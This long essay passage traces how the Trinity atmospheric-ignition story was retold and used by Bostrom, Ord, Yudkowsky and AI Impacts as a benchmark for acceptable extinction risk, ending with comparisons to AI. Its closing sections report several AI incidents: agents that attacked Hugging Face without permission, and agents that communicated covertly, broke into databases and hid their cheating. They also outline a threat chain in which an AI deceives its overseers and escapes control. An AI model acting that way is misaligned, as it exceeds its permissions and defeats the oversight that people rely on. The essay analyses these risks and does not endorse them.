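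This evidence is limited. Teller was remembering a conversation from decades earlier, and Konopinski, who was also there, could not recall the figures. Fermi might even have invented the joke for Trinity and reused it afterwards. He may also have been making a serious point, perhaps that what physicists call miracles happen more often than physicists expect. That is close to Ellsberg's point about unreliable models and a sensible belief for an experimentalist, but it is not an estimate of the chance that the atmosphere would ignite. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi had offered his bet at the test just to relieve the tension, which also fits a joke better than a forecast.

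The notes of a talk by Ellsberg, in Foresight Institute's *Nuclear Risks*, stay closer to the original story. In them, Fermi says that the bomb will not blow up everything "excepting a miracle", and puts the chance of a miracle at ten per cent, so a reader can see that he might be joking. Matheny reduced the remark to a probability, and LaForge presented that probability as a private admission.

Of all the changes, this one makes the physicists look most reckless. Ten per cent is more than 30,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. Someone who believes both figures has to conclude that the project far exceeded its own limit and that its best experimental physicist knew it.

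Ellsberg's interview also contains a comparison with Hitler that has become stronger in much the same way as it is retold. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled telling him that a bomb might set the earth on fire, and Ellsberg reports from Speer only that Hitler was "not delighted" with the idea. Robert Wiblin, the interviewer, had just called the worry one reason why Hitler did not want to pursue a bomb. A reader commenting on Wellerstein's blog went further and wrote that Hitler "said no to the bomb" after hearing of it. Hitler's dislike of the idea does not show that he cancelled a bomb because of it. Each stronger version makes the Americans look worse, since in the last one even Hitler refused a risk that they accepted.

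### Doubt on the morning of the test

In many retellings, the physicists are still wondering as the countdown ends whether they are about to kill everyone. According to the notes of Ellsberg's talk, Fermi had been worried "up to the day of the test". The headline of Piper's *The True Story Behind Oppenheimer's Atomic Test* (2023) says that the test just might have ended the world, and the subheading adds that an "unlikely" chance of this did not stop the project.

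To support the same picture, LaForge writes that General Groves drafted a press release "rather than halting the test", in case the explosion was larger than expected and killed Oppenheimer and the other observers. Groves was sensibly preparing for a local accident with a new explosive, since a press release would have been useless if the atmosphere had ignited.

Inverse's *Did Oppenheimer Really Worry About Setting the Atmosphere on Fire?* goes to the other extreme and says that by the morning of 16 July "everyone knew" they were not about to destroy the world. That is true of Bethe and probably of most of the theorists who had studied the problem, but not of everyone at the site. Conant thought for a moment that the air had caught fire, and Hawkins doubted that the experimentalists would have treated any calculation as final.

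Conant's fright in 1945, however, is poor evidence that anyone had expected the worst beforehand, because people had the same thought in 1954. Clark's message of 2001 repeats a story from the memoir of Bernard O'Keefe, who was in the firing bunker at Castle Bravo. In his account, experienced observers fifty miles away watched the fireball grow and thought for a few seconds that the atmosphere had ignited. They thought so even though physicists had rechecked the calculation and the first full-scale hydrogen explosion, in 1952, had not ignited the atmosphere.

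The lesson depends on how much doubt remained. Writers can present the story as a reckless gamble only if the physicists ignored a serious doubt, or as an example of care only if they removed it. The evidence lies between these versions, since the theorists had good reasons for confidence but some of their colleagues would have allowed for an unknown error.

### Changes to the people and the physics

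Changing who raised the worry usually makes no difference. Whether it was Fermi or Teller, a physicist on the project noticed a possible catastrophe and his colleagues looked into it. The same goes for a change Horgan points out in the film *Oppenheimer*, where Oppenheimer consults Einstein instead of Compton.

Changes to the physics are harder to judge. *When Scientists Gambled with Mankind's Destruction*, from May 2018, describes the danger as a chain reaction of neutrons spreading from atom to atom, fuelled by the oxygen and nitrogen in the air. This confuses fusion with fission. A uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release more neutrons, sustaining a chain. Nitrogen and oxygen do not do that, and Teller's worry was that nitrogen nuclei would fuse in extreme heat. The error helps the post's argument that nobody could have had any confidence until a bomb had gone off.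 A neutron chain in the air has no obvious stopping point, whereas the physicists had calculated that radiation would stop fusion.

Inverse instead changes the reason for safety, saying that atoms in the atmosphere are not packed densely enough for fusion to work. Density affects how large a region the bomb must heat and how easily radiation escapes. But it mostly cancels out of the comparison in LA-602, because denser air would fuse and radiate faster in about the same proportion. Inverse's conclusion is still right, so the error doesn't matter to readers who only want to know whether the physicists were right.

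The most common version is that the air might burn, and the physicists' own wording encouraged it. LA-602 has "ignition" in its title and describes modes of "burning", and LaForge's 2025 headline has the physicists lighting a match. Taken literally, as oxygen feeding an ordinary fire, the worry is silly, because oxygen and nitrogen absorb heat when they combine and so cannot keep a fire going. Lightning heats them to tens of thousands of degrees every day without setting the sky alight. A reader who pictures an ordinary fire will therefore wonder why Teller needed Bethe to rule it out.

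## The story as the first man-made existential risk

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) used the ignition story as an example of an existential risk, which he defined as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He thought there had probably been no significant existential risks before the mid-twentieth century, apart from a large comet or asteroid, and certainly none that people could have done anything about. He wrote that the explosion of the first atomic bomb was the first man-made existential risk.

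The first man-made existential risk Bostrom had in mind was the ignition of the atmosphere, which he said in the same passage was physically impossible. He cites Bill Joy's *Wired* essay and thanks Joy for discussions, so he may have taken the story from there, but he left out the three-in-a-million figure, and his argument doesn't depend on having a figure.

### How an impossible event can be a risk

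Bostrom measured a risk by how many people it threatens, how badly it would affect them, and how probable it is. Nobody disputes the first two for a burning atmosphere. He defined probability as the "best current subjective estimate," so the risk depends on what people know at the time. Compton's limit could apply only to a risk of this kind.

People have to make decisions with the knowledge they have at the time. According to Bostrom, what was known in 1945 left some probability that the bomb would ignite the air and kill everyone. So the test carried an existential risk. Physicists became sure only later that air cannot burn in this way.

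Bostrom needed this idea because the rest of his paper is mostly about technologies that did not exist yet, such as self-replicating nanomachines and superintelligent computers. Nobody could say whether the disasters he described were physically possible. If only possible disasters counted as risks, people would often have to wait for the disaster to find out whether there had been a risk, and they can't learn from extinction by trial and error. He applied the same reasoning to nuclear war, which he called an existential risk as long as we can't be sure it would not exterminate humanity.

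He wrote that the nuclear arsenals of the Cold War were a "much greater" existential risk than the Trinity test, and he did not claim that the danger at Trinity was large. He also called his point about subjective risk the core wisdom of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against harms they have not yet proved. He warned that stronger versions of the principle easily become simplistic.

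Four years later, in *Dinosaurs, Dodos, Humans?*, an article for the World Economic Forum's annual *Global Agenda*, Bostrom (2006) wrote slightly more carefully that the detonation "may have been" the first man-made existential risk. He seems unsure only whether it was the first, because he goes on to say without qualification that an existential risk was present. He does not explain the change, but it is sensible. If any probability above zero is enough, it is hard to show that no earlier experiment qualified.

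The editors of *Global Agenda* put the heading "Perception is reality" above this passage, which makes the argument sound worse than it is. Bostrom's test depends on the knowledge and understanding available at the time, so a groundless panic would not count as a risk. A danger that well-informed people had good reason to suspect would count even if everybody ignored it.

### Was there still a risk in July 1945?

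Bostrom's example may not meet his own standard. If a risk depends on what people know, and the people who knew most had ruled out ignition by calculation, then perhaps no risk remained by the time of the test.

Bethe told Horgan that the later papers by Konopinski and a colleague had put the question "at rest". According to Nautilus, he also said in 1982 that in Oppenheimer's place he would not have bothered to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Compton.

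Some retellings avoid this objection by changing the dates. In Jason Matheny's version, reproduced by CSET, the calculations come only after the test. *Forestalling Atmospheric Ignition* asks the reader to imagine being a senior Manhattan Project scientist who first hears of the danger in April 1945, three months before the test. This makes a good thought experiment, but it leaves out nearly three years of work and leaves the reader with far more doubt than the Los Alamos theorists had reason to feel.

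The objection has some merit once the dates are corrected. The doubt was greatest in the summer of 1942, before Bethe had done his estimate and before any bomb existed. By the time one did, the physicists had much better reasons to think it would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom dated the risk to the detonation, when the doubt was smallest.

The risk was probably not zero, though. In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of filmed recollections, Teller said that the wartime estimates had "proved, I think sufficiently" that the nitrogen in the air would not react. But he was glad that measurements at Oak Ridge and calculations by Lowell Wood had increased the assurance after the war, which suggests he had not been completely sure before. His October 1945 letter to Fermi, in which he mentioned long extrapolations from known facts, also suggests this.

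The wartime calculations greatly reduced the risk but did not quite eliminate it. That is enough for the test to count as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, though the term is then a rather weak description. Calling the test an existential risk suggests that humanity narrowly escaped, but the argument supports only the claim that well-informed people could not have justified giving catastrophe a probability of exactly zero.

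### When the safety argument may be wrong

In a short section of his 2002 paper on "physics disasters", Bostrom also compared the bomb-builders' worry to modern worries about particle accelerators, which smash particles together at very high energies. Physicists had discussed whether such a collision might create a small black hole, or a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that could convert the whole planet into more of itself. Bostrom accepted that these disasters seemed impossible under the best theories. But he pointed out that physicists run the experiments because they don't really know what will happen, and that they keep discovering strange things. He suggested a public watchdog that could commission reviews of hazardous experiments in advance.

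The question here is how far anyone should trust a calculation that finds no danger. Three researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute put it into a formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They argue that a reader should not simply adopt this figure, because it is the chance of catastrophe *if the report's argument is sound*. The full probability is

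P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, which is the figure the report supplies. P(X|not A) is the probability of X if the argument is flawed.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, and the reader gives it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that a flaw would probably be harmless, so that the chance of catastrophe even then is one in a thousand. The formula gives

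(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second product, so a more reassuring report would hardly help. If the report had said one in a trillion, the answer would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a paper on how courts should treat such experiments, applies this reasoning to a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A number that small mostly shows how little the calculation itself contributes to the remaining risk.

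The same applies to a report that finds the catastrophe impossible, as Bethe did in his reply to Dudley. The first product is then zero, but the second remains.

Ord and colleagues based their figure of one in a thousand partly on the rate at which journals retract papers. An analysis of biomedical papers found about six retractions per 100,000, but estimated that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite hospital studies which imply that about one or two per cent of drug doses are wrong. These figures are rough evidence about nuclear physics, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may be more reliable.

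Their example from physics is closer. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State ran for five years on a safety case that relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind. Max Tegmark and Bostrom then noticed that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They repaired the argument and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. Experts had missed a real flaw in an important safety argument, but its conclusion appears to have been right.

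That second fact matters for Trinity because P(X|not A) is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues say we have very little idea what it should be for the Large Hadron Collider. If we treat the ignition calculation as having found a chance of zero and apply Compton's limit of three in a million, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would be acceptable only if the chance of ignition given a flaw was below 0.3 per cent. For a one-in-a-hundred chance of a flaw, the limit would be 0.03 per cent. We cannot tell from the physics alone whether the chance of ignition given a flaw was that low.

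Ord and colleagues answer several objections to the formula. One is that doubt about an argument could just as well mean the danger is smaller than calculated. That is true in general, but a probability already close to zero can fall only slightly. Another is that every argument might be flawed, so no amount of work would ever be enough. They reply that a second, independent argument helps a great deal, because both would have to fail. The case against ignition had something like a second argument. Even if the physicists had misjudged how fast hot air loses energy, no bomb could heat enough air to the temperatures that worried them.

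A third complaint is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two possibilities cancel out. A reader commenting on a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, made the same complaint about Trinity, suggesting that the atmosphere might have ignited if the physicists had *not* set off the bomb. But the possibilities don't cancel out in this case, because the physicists had a particular reaction in mind and were about to create conditions new to the Earth's surface, while nobody has suggested how leaving the bomb alone could ignite anything. This also gives Bostrom's "first" a more useful meaning, which is that Trinity may have been the first time people had a specific scientific reason to ask whether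 their next experiment could kill everyone.

### Castle Bravo beside Trinity

*Probing the Improbable* divides the ways an argument can fail into theory, model and calculation. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a failure of calculation, because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was a failure of theory, since nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the planet. Ord and colleagues chose Castle Bravo as their example of a failure of the model. The bomb's designers understood the underlying physics but left out an important reaction.

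That reaction involved lithium-7, the form of lithium they had expected to contribute nothing. Fast neutrons split it, which produced more fuel for fusion. *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, gives the yield as 2.5 times the expected six megatons and describes fallout over roughly 7,000 square miles. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

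In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He writes that we may regard it as lucky that the physicists got the Castle Bravo calculation wrong and not the one about igniting the atmosphere. He then imagines a world, "Castle Bravissimo", where a nuclear explosion can ignite the atmosphere, this is as easy to overlook as the effect of lithium-7, and history ends in 1945.

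This thought experiment is about a different world and doesn't show how likely such a mistake was in ours. Bostrom also doesn't think it is a perfect example of accidental destruction. If careful work had shown a one per cent chance of ignition, he suggests, the project's leaders might still have gone ahead for fear of a German bomb, and rivalry would have been partly to blame. His clearer example is an accelerator that unexpectedly produces strangelets. For that case, he cites Ord and colleagues' point that a hidden flaw in the analysis is far more likely than a freak event the analysis allowed for.

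Toby Ord made the comparison better known in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to a review in The Irish Times, he dates the start of a new era of heightened existential risk to Trinity. Ord observes that the physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations and got one of them wrong. He concludes that this record was not good enough to stake humanity's future on, though he makes clear that he is not putting the chance of igniting the atmosphere at 50 per cent.

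That is a reasonable warning, but two cases are a very small sample, and people remember Castle Bravo because it went wrong. Readers have also drawn harsher lessons from Ord's book. *The Precipice* (2020), a blog review by Bayesian Investor, lists the ignition question among Ord's evidence that experts are careless about tiny risks of catastrophe. But the mistake about lithium at Castle Bravo does not show that anyone was careless in judging whether nitrogen in the atmosphere could ignite.

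### Whether the errors are comparable

A commenter on that review disputed the charge of carelessness. He remembered a declassified 1943 study that found a safety factor of about ten million, even for an explosion much larger than its authors knew how to make. When someone else brought up Castle Bravo, he asked how far off that prediction had been. It was off by a factor of 2.5, which is tiny next to ten million.

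His memory of the study is weak evidence, because he gives no title and may have been thinking of LA-602. But his reply doesn't depend on the exact figure. Every extra reaction in a hydrogen bomb's fuel adds to its yield, so overlooking one directly changes the result, whereas a fire in the atmosphere has to cross a threshold before it can spread. The Irish Times mentions that an atomic explosion would be hotter than the centre of the sun, at 15 million degrees, but the margin in LA-602 was smallest at a temperature more than 6,000 times higher than that.

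However, comparing 2.5 with ten million is a little too simple. The prediction of Castle Bravo's total yield was wrong by a factor of 2.5, but the designers had expected almost nothing from lithium-7, so their estimate of that contribution was wrong by much more. The smallest safety factor in LA-602 was only 1.6. Fusion releasing 2.5 times as much energy as the physicists assumed would have eliminated that margin.

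The temperature and how the physicists handled uncertainty both helped protect the ignition argument from error. The designers of Castle Bravo in effect set an uncertain reaction to zero. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller deliberately exaggerated theirs, so if they were wrong about it, the air was most likely safer than they calculated. According to the project's official history, quoted by Restricted Data, the calculation also depended mainly on the electrical forces between nuclei, which physicists understood very well. It is less certain that the calculations done before Trinity were equally pessimistic.

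None of this protects against a process nobody had thought of. Ord (2022), in a report on lessons from the atomic bomb, gives examples of how large the resulting errors can be. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin estimated that a chain reaction would need 44 tons of uranium. Less than a year later, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls considered fast neutrons in nearly pure uranium-235 and arrived at "a pound or two". Their figure was too low, but the correct one was measured in kilograms. Once physicists were considering the right process, their estimates were much better. In 1941, four years before Hiroshima, a British report predicted the energy released per kilogram of uranium quite accurately.

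Perrin's figure was too high by a factor of several hundred. Even with an error that large, a bomb would not have reached the temperatures that mattered in LA-602. But the error shows how far off a calculation can be when it starts from the wrong process, and the physicists in 1945 should have worried most about that kind of error. The Livermore laboratory did not check a more complex kind of burning until thirty years after the test.

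## The story as a model for checking a fatal risk

Some writers hold up the bomb physicists as an example because they took a far-fetched danger seriously and wrote down the doubts they still had. Yudkowsky made this case in a blog post of 19 June 2008. He called the physicists' report, LA-602, the first technical analysis he knew of that dealt with an uncertain danger of human-caused extinction. He thought curious people had written it to find an answer, whereas the RHIC Review, a safety report on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, was "a work of public relations".

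### A secret report and a public one

The RHIC Review grew out of a letter to *Scientific American*, in which Walter Wagner suggested that the collider might create a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was impossible, but he mentioned strangelets as a slightly more plausible danger. The media picked up the story, and a committee of physicists looked into it. Robert Jaffe, the review's main author, told an MIT student in 2002 that Wilczek had to serve on the committee as penance for his part in this. Jaffe also said that no scientist who understood the physics had seen the slightest threat. The committee existed to take other people's fears seriously.

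Yudkowsky concluded that everyone had known what answer the committee would give. The review opens with six pages of conclusions for general readers and puts the physics in eighteen pages of appendices. He complained that reading it had made him no more certain that the collider was safe, because a reader who can't redo the physics has to trust that the committee really looked for arguments against its own view. He did not think the collider was dangerous.

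Yudkowsky had judged the physicists more favorably in 2001, when he wrote on the Extropians list that they made "a good case" that strangelets could appear only if a long series of worst-case assumptions all held at once. His one reservation was that he found nothing about strangelets getting into the collider's liquid helium coolant. Jaffe's later interview may have changed Yudkowsky's mind about how the committee had worked. But it is hard to see how a report that makes a good case could leave a reader no more certain than before.

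The 2008 post also proposes that physicists write such a report as if somebody would shoot a hostage for any mistaken argument in it, even one that did not affect the conclusion. The number of lives at stake helps explain such a strict standard. About 6.7 billion people were alive in 2008, so a mistake that raised the chance of extinction by one in 6.7 billion would cause one death on average.

Yudkowsky made LA-602 look more candid than it is. He quoted its last pages as admitting a "distinct possibility" that some other kind of burning could sustain itself, and used the phrase as an example of what no scientist could write today. The actual word is "distant", which admits much less. LA-602 also begins by asserting its conclusions in the abstract, though Yudkowsky wrote that it does not. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had some evidence by August 1946, because several atomic bombs had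 exploded without igniting the air.

Still, some evidence from 1946 suggests that physicists wrote differently in secret than in public. In March, Bethe told the public that existing bombs were safe by enormous margins. In August, the three physicists called their shrinking safety factor "disquieting" in a classified report. However, the three were partly thinking of much larger bombs than Bethe was, and Bethe was just as confident in 1991, when no project depended on his answer.

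### Whether secrecy would help

Yudkowsky blamed the change on a "Gotcha!" attitude to risk. A physicist who admits to even a tiny, uncertain danger threatens the funding of the whole field, he argued, so physicists stop asking the question. He concluded that people could get an honest assessment of such a risk only if the project was classified, the scientists wrote for other scientists, and the public had to wait fifty years to read the report.

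One reader thought money explained the difference better. In this account, Teller and his colleagues could mention the remaining risks because they expected a military project to be funded anyway, while the collider physicists had no such assurance. This fits the evidence at least as well as Yudkowsky's explanation. The bomb project was both secret and well funded, so the comparison can't show whether secrecy or funding mattered, but the two explanations suggest different remedies. If money was the problem, institutions could guarantee funding for the people who check for dangers and still publish the results.

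Another reader suggested that the Los Alamos physicists were more careful because they had moral doubts about their work. That may be true of some of them, but it hardly explains Teller's care, since he was campaigning for a much bigger bomb.

The computer scientist Hal Finney made a more basic objection. He argued that a report the public can't read does not help the public decide which risks to take, so a committee would have to decide in secret. He also doubted that particle physicists would be unbiased about machines they had spent years getting approved, even when writing for each other. He thought it lucky that the physicists behind LA-602 had not been committed to further tests. But Teller was as committed to them as almost anyone, and he still put his name to a report that admitted its own weaknesses, which weakens Finney's point about bias.

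Yudkowsky endorsed Finney's comment and wrote that he did not know how to solve the general problem. He said he was claiming only that a classified analysis is better than none, other things being equal, which is much more modest than the claim in his post.

Other readers worried that secrecy protects poor work as well as honest work, and two recollections that readers added to the discussion give this some support. The mathematician Richard Hamming remembered a man at Los Alamos asking him, shortly before the first test, to check the arithmetic in a calculation about igniting the atmosphere. Hamming found no mistake, but said he could not vouch for the formulas for how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei react, since nobody had done experiments at the energies needed. The man told him to check only the arithmetic, not the physics. Sam Cohen, who later became known for the neutron bomb, recalled Teller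 assuring an audience at the laboratory that a hydrogen bomb would not burn up the air and that the safety factor was about ten. When someone asked how accurate the data were, Teller smiled and said they might be off by a factor of ten.

Both men told these stories long afterwards, and Cohen added that later measurements showed a far larger margin. Even so, the stories are not evidence that scientists become careful just because the public isn't watching. Publication also has the clear advantage that outsiders can check the work. Tegmark and Bostrom found the flaw in the collider's safety case because they could read it, while LA-602 stayed secret until 1973.

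A public study by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano, from the same month as Yudkowsky's post, is a good counterexample to his conclusion. It examined the danger from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, and one reader of the post thought they had done a much better job than the RHIC committee. Physicists expect tiny black holes to evaporate through Hawking radiation, but Giddings and Mangano supposed that they don't and calculated how fast one would grow inside a planet, a white dwarf or a neutron star. White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop black holes created by cosmic rays. If such black holes could destroy the Earth quickly, they would have destroyed these stars long ago, and astronomers can see that the stars have survived. Like the physicists in 1946, Giddings and Mangano assumed the worst about what they did not know.

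### Why there is no LA-602 for AI

In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not worry about risks that people can calculate to be tiny while there were others that looked large and that nobody could calculate. He did not name AI there, but it was his main concern, and later writers have explicitly contrasted AI with risks that can be calculated.

By September 2026, AI researchers were admitting to a danger, which he had said scientists could no longer do. A senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance of human extinction at 10 per cent. *We're all going to die?*, a political scientist's newsletter essay from that month, lists other estimates, including 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25 per cent from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The field they worked in or alongside still attracted huge investment despite these admissions.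 But none of them had a calculation like the one in LA-602.

Mookie Tenembaum emphasizes this difference in Diario Las Américas' *La lección que la inteligencia artificial no quiere aprender* ("The lesson artificial intelligence does not want to learn"). Teller's fear, he argues, came with a complete mechanism, specifying which nuclei would react and at what temperature, so Bethe could check it by calculation. He describes the fear about AI as a chain of hypotheses in which a machine gains capability, then autonomy, then deceives its overseers, gathers resources, escapes control and causes a catastrophe. Nobody, he argues, has a number for any of these steps. He predicts that no laboratory will ever publish a reproducible calculation of the risk of extinction.

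He is right that the percentages are not calculations. If each of his six steps has a 70 per cent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, the whole chain has a chance of about 12 per cent. If each step has a 30 per cent chance, the total falls to about 0.07 per cent. Reasonable people could choose either figure for most of the steps, so the estimate depends almost entirely on guesses. For the same reason, nobody can use the chain to show that the danger is negligible.

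*We're all going to die?* distinguishes risk, where people know how often each outcome occurs, as in a lottery, from uncertainty, where they have no past cases from which to work this out. The political scientist places threats to human existence under uncertainty and treats the percentages as statements of personal confidence. The physicists had no past cases either, since nobody had seen an atmosphere ignite, but they had a theory to work from.

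The physicists did not need to know everything that went into the theory, because they could assume a worst case in place of the missing measurement of nitrogen fusion. There is no known equivalent for AI. Researchers can't say how capable a future system could become, or the most harm a system of a given capability could do, so they can't assume a worst case and still get a reassuring answer. Max Tegmark's call for companies to calculate the chance of losing control of an AI faces this difficulty.

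A 2024 paper by Vojtěch Kovařík, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson, *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?*, examines why it is so hard to check whether AI could cause human extinction. They start from a hypothesis they call "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", which holds that virtually any goal, if an AI pursues it to the extreme, will lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether it is true, but ask what a mathematical model would need to contain before anyone could use it to judge the arguments for it. Each condition they identify makes the model considerably more complicated, and a model that meets all of them may be too complicated to analyse. They conclude that the danger could be real or imaginary, and that scientists might not be able to tell which with current methods.

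A more basic problem than the shortage of data is that a simplified model of AI may leave out the danger it is meant to test. For example, if the AI in a model can only move pieces on a chessboard, the model will never show anyone dying, however badly someone has chosen the AI's goal. In LA-602, the physicists could simplify safely because they knew which simplifications made ignition look more likely.

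Parts of the problem are easier to study. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a 2026 essay by two sceptics in Breakthrough Journal, discusses AI agents that communicated covertly, broke into outside databases and hid their cheating. The sceptics see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but these are still observations about some of the steps in Tenembaum's chain. They call for examining the proposed routes to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the probability estimates. This seems to be the closest AI researchers can come to the physicists' method at present. It could make some steps much less uncertain, but it would not produce a probability for the whole chain.

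### Who has to prove what

A single phrase can change who seems to bear the burden of proof. In 2022 the AI Safety Arguments Competition offered prizes for short arguments that might persuade policymakers, company managers and researchers to take AI risk seriously. One entry uses the ignition story with the phrase "no consensus that the atmosphere will not ignite". At Trinity, the theorists who had studied the problem did agree that the air would be safe. The entry compares AI development to an imagined test that goes ahead without such agreement.

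When experts disagree about whether the air will ignite, there is no consensus that it won't and no consensus that it will. The double negative in "no consensus that it won't" is effective because it suggests that the builders should wait until everyone agrees the test is safe. Saying there is "no consensus that it will" describes the same disagreement but suggests that they may continue until everyone agrees the test is dangerous.

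*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security Newswire, tells much the same history and calls for the same discipline with AI. But it asks for more evidence mainly from those who warn of catastrophe.

Its target is an essay that Amodei published on 12 September. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that Amodei wanted the AI industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to the first part of a three-part plan. That summer, agents inside OpenAI had gone onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one controller, to take over the internet within six to twelve months.

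The commentary's best argument is about the common practice of weighing a danger by its expected deaths, as AI Impacts did with Compton's limit. If the harm is human extinction, even a minute probability can seem to justify almost any precaution, especially to anyone who also counts future generations. The conclusion depends on a probability that nobody has calculated, and the size of the disaster is no evidence of how likely it is. The writer therefore wants analysts to assess capability, likelihood and consequence separately. That is good advice, but decision-makers still have to combine the three, and a worse outcome is a good reason to act at a lower probability.

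Amodei's warning is an odd example of the problem. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* quotes him calling the botnet "my worry" and putting the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. That loss would be huge, but unlike extinction it would not outweigh everything on the other side of the calculation. The warning is also much easier to check than a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because people can test part of the claim by measuring how well AI agents break into computers, and the period he named ends in September 2027.

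The writer also points out that most people can't judge the most advanced AI systems for themselves and have to trust the experts who build them. Yudkowsky had said something similar about readers of the RHIC Review, but he feared that experts would use that trust to reassure people too easily, while the commentary is about experts alarming them without enough evidence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes how even sincere researchers can alarm people this way. Inside a laboratory, a 10 per cent estimate may be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but the public hears it as a safety alarm, since almost nobody would board a plane with those odds.

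The two sides agree about what happened in the 1940s, and both accept that a serious possibility of catastrophe deserves investigation. Yudkowsky told a sceptical reader in 2008 that such a possibility called for "Not prohibition, analysis", and the commentary allows for serious investigation of Amodei's fears. They disagree about what people should do when the investigation can't give a clear answer.

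The commentary's account of the physicists counts against its conclusion. It praises them for investigating until the evidence could "bear the weight of the decision" about whether to explode a bomb. Although Teller had made the extraordinary claim, nobody required him to prove that the air would burn. His colleagues set out to show that it would not. Compton's memoir goes further and says that the bombs must never be made without a firm and reliable conclusion, which puts the whole burden of proof on the builders.

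But that precedent is weaker than it looks. Compton wrote his rule down after the theorists had satisfied it, so it never forced him to give up the bomb. The burden of proof was also easy to accept because Bethe's first check took him only a day or so. If AI companies had to meet the same standard with no calculation available, they might have to stop for years or permanently, and people who expect great benefits from AI can reasonably ask for strong evidence before accepting that. A fair rule would probably require little evidence for an investigation, more for a temporary delay, and a great deal for a permanent ban. It would also require more evidence from the builders as their systems became able to do more harm.

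Diario Las Américas' columnist adds that the physicists kept working while they calculated, and that nobody asked for a law or an agreement between rivals. They could keep working safely because only an explosion could have ignited the air. AI development has no such clear point where danger begins. According to Franzen, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal ones, so the harm came from a company's own research.

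## The story as a benchmark for acceptable odds

Some writers use the story to set a limit on the acceptable risk of killing everyone. They take the limit from Arthur Compton, who, by Pearl Buck's account, would have stopped the bomb project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. AI researchers often put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 5 or 10 per cent. These writers conclude that AI developers are accepting odds that the bomb's builders would have refused.

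The gap is so wide that large errors in either number would not close it. But the argument holds only if the numbers measure the same kind of thing and if Compton's limit, for which Buck is the only source, is a standard that other people should meet.

### Five cases of scientists weighing catastrophe

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made the comparison in detail in a December 2023 essay. The essay covers five groups of scientists who considered whether their work could end the world: the bomb physicists, the biologists who first combined DNA from different organisms, physicists at particle colliders, astronomers who want to send messages to extraterrestrials, and AI researchers.

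The essay calculates that Compton's limit of three in a million meant about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. That figure is an average over many imagined repetitions of the gamble, since in any one of them either everybody dies or nobody does. The figure also leaves out everyone born later. The essay cites an analysis that puts the number of future people between 10¹³ and 10⁵⁴, and even the lower number raises the expected loss to 30 million lives. For one person, however, three in a million is roughly the risk of dying in a single skydiving jump. The essay accepts that Compton's limit may have been reasonable, given how much he thought depended on the project.

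The collider physicists disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. One group, writing for the European laboratory CERN, calculated that the chance of a catastrophe at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was at most two in 100 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound". The RHIC Review at first described its own bounds as comfortable, but its final version declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Adrian Kent objected that two in 100 million still meant 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would allow the experiment if it were certain to kill 120 people. Starting from the radiation risks that regulators tolerate, he proposed a limit of one in 10¹⁵ a year, or one in 10²² if future generations count.

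The biologists had no number for the risk. In 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to halt some of the DNA experiments, and they did. A conference the next year let most of the work resume under strict rules. Berg later recalled that the committee thought there was probably little or no risk, but "nobody could say zero risk". The astronomers have argued since about 2005 over whether a hostile civilisation might hear their messages, and they have not agreed on a limit or a halt.

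The essay cites a survey in which the median researcher gave AI a 5 to 10 per cent chance of causing an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. Hardly anyone had named an acceptable risk, but the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that his limit "might be as high as" 2 per cent if people would learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. AI Impacts calculates that a 2 per cent risk amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

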